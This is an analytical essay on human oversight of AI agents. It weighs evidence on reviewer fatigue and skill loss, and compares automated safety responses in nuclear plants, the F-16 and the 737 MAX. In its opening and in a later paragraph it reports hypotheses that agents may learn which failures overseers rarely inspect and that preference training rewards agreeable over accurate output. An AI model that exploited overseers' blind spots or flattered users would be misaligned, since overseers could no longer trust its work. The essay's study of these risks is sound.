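Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train it on that approval. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will make such summaries more common, which will encourage users to check even less. An agent might also learn which failures its overseers rarely inspect.

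The evidence is strongest for the demands on attention, which fit decades of experiments on monitoring. The evidence for lost skill is weaker, since much of it comes from users' own accounts and from tasks such as writing essays with a language model. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis, but the paper doesn't measure it. Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupt their agents more often than new users do, which complicates this account but doesn't show that they interrupt at the right times.

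Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt in time. Their argument is more convincing for office software than for nuclear plants, where crews already practise rare events in simulators.

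Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records can help, but they reject the objection that these will solve the problem. They argue that explanations may be wrong and may lead people to accept an answer too readily. Stein describes a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states that supports their argument. Advice from a deliberately biased AI model reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With explanations added, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the clinicians' unaided level, and the difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant.

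Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances in alignment that some people expect will make human oversight of AI unnecessary. They add that training on users' preferences can reward fluent, agreeable output over accurate output.

One proposal is to combine several remedies, including recorded first judgements, planted errors, breaks, job rotation and regular practice without AI, and to bar anyone who benefits from an agent's output from approving it. An organisation could also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. This is workplace surveillance, and people may learn to game the measure. Reviewers may also get faster because they are improving, so the organisation would need planted errors or some other test to distinguish improvement from less careful review.

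### Automating the response

Better oversight of the kind Mitchell and colleagues want won't prevent harm when a person can't act in time. On the earlier assumptions, a crew that needs a median of eight minutes to respond but has only three will be late about 95% of the time, however good its judgement.

Nuclear plants already automate some of these responses. Bye describes a safety loop, separate from the ordinary controllers, that shuts the plant down in an emergency. Designers make it dependable with diverse equipment, analogue backups and formal verification. He doesn't think the loop is ready for AI. He is more open to AI in ordinary control, such as keeping a tank's level steady, if engineers can restrict its inputs and outputs and test it for that one job. A conventional backup would protect the plant if the AI failed.

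When an F-16 fighter is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, an automatic system rolls the aircraft upright and makes it climb. Pilots can override the system, and because it acts only at the last moment, it seldom interferes with those who are flying low on purpose. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots since 2014.

Automating the response removes the operator's delay and mistaken overrides, but the machine can miss hazards and raise false alarms. MCAS, the software on the 737 MAX, shows the risk of relying on a single sensor for an automatic response. Bye thinks people must remain involved in safety because some of the designers' assumptions will always be wrong. He also doubts that people who have only monitored a system for a long time will still be able to step in.

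The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues recommend firm limits on what an agent may do without approval, and automatic checks for properties that don't require human judgement. For instance, software that blocks every payment above a certain amount prevents a large mistaken transfer even if the user can't read as fast as the agent acts.

At the gas plant, an automatic trip could cut the incoming gas if vessel B's pressure reached its limit. The crew would still decide whether the diversion from vessel A was justified, but the roughly 6% of responses that came too late would end in a shutdown instead of an overloaded vessel. The trip would need its own pressure sensor, because a fault in a shared one could give the controller a false reading and disable the trip at the same time.
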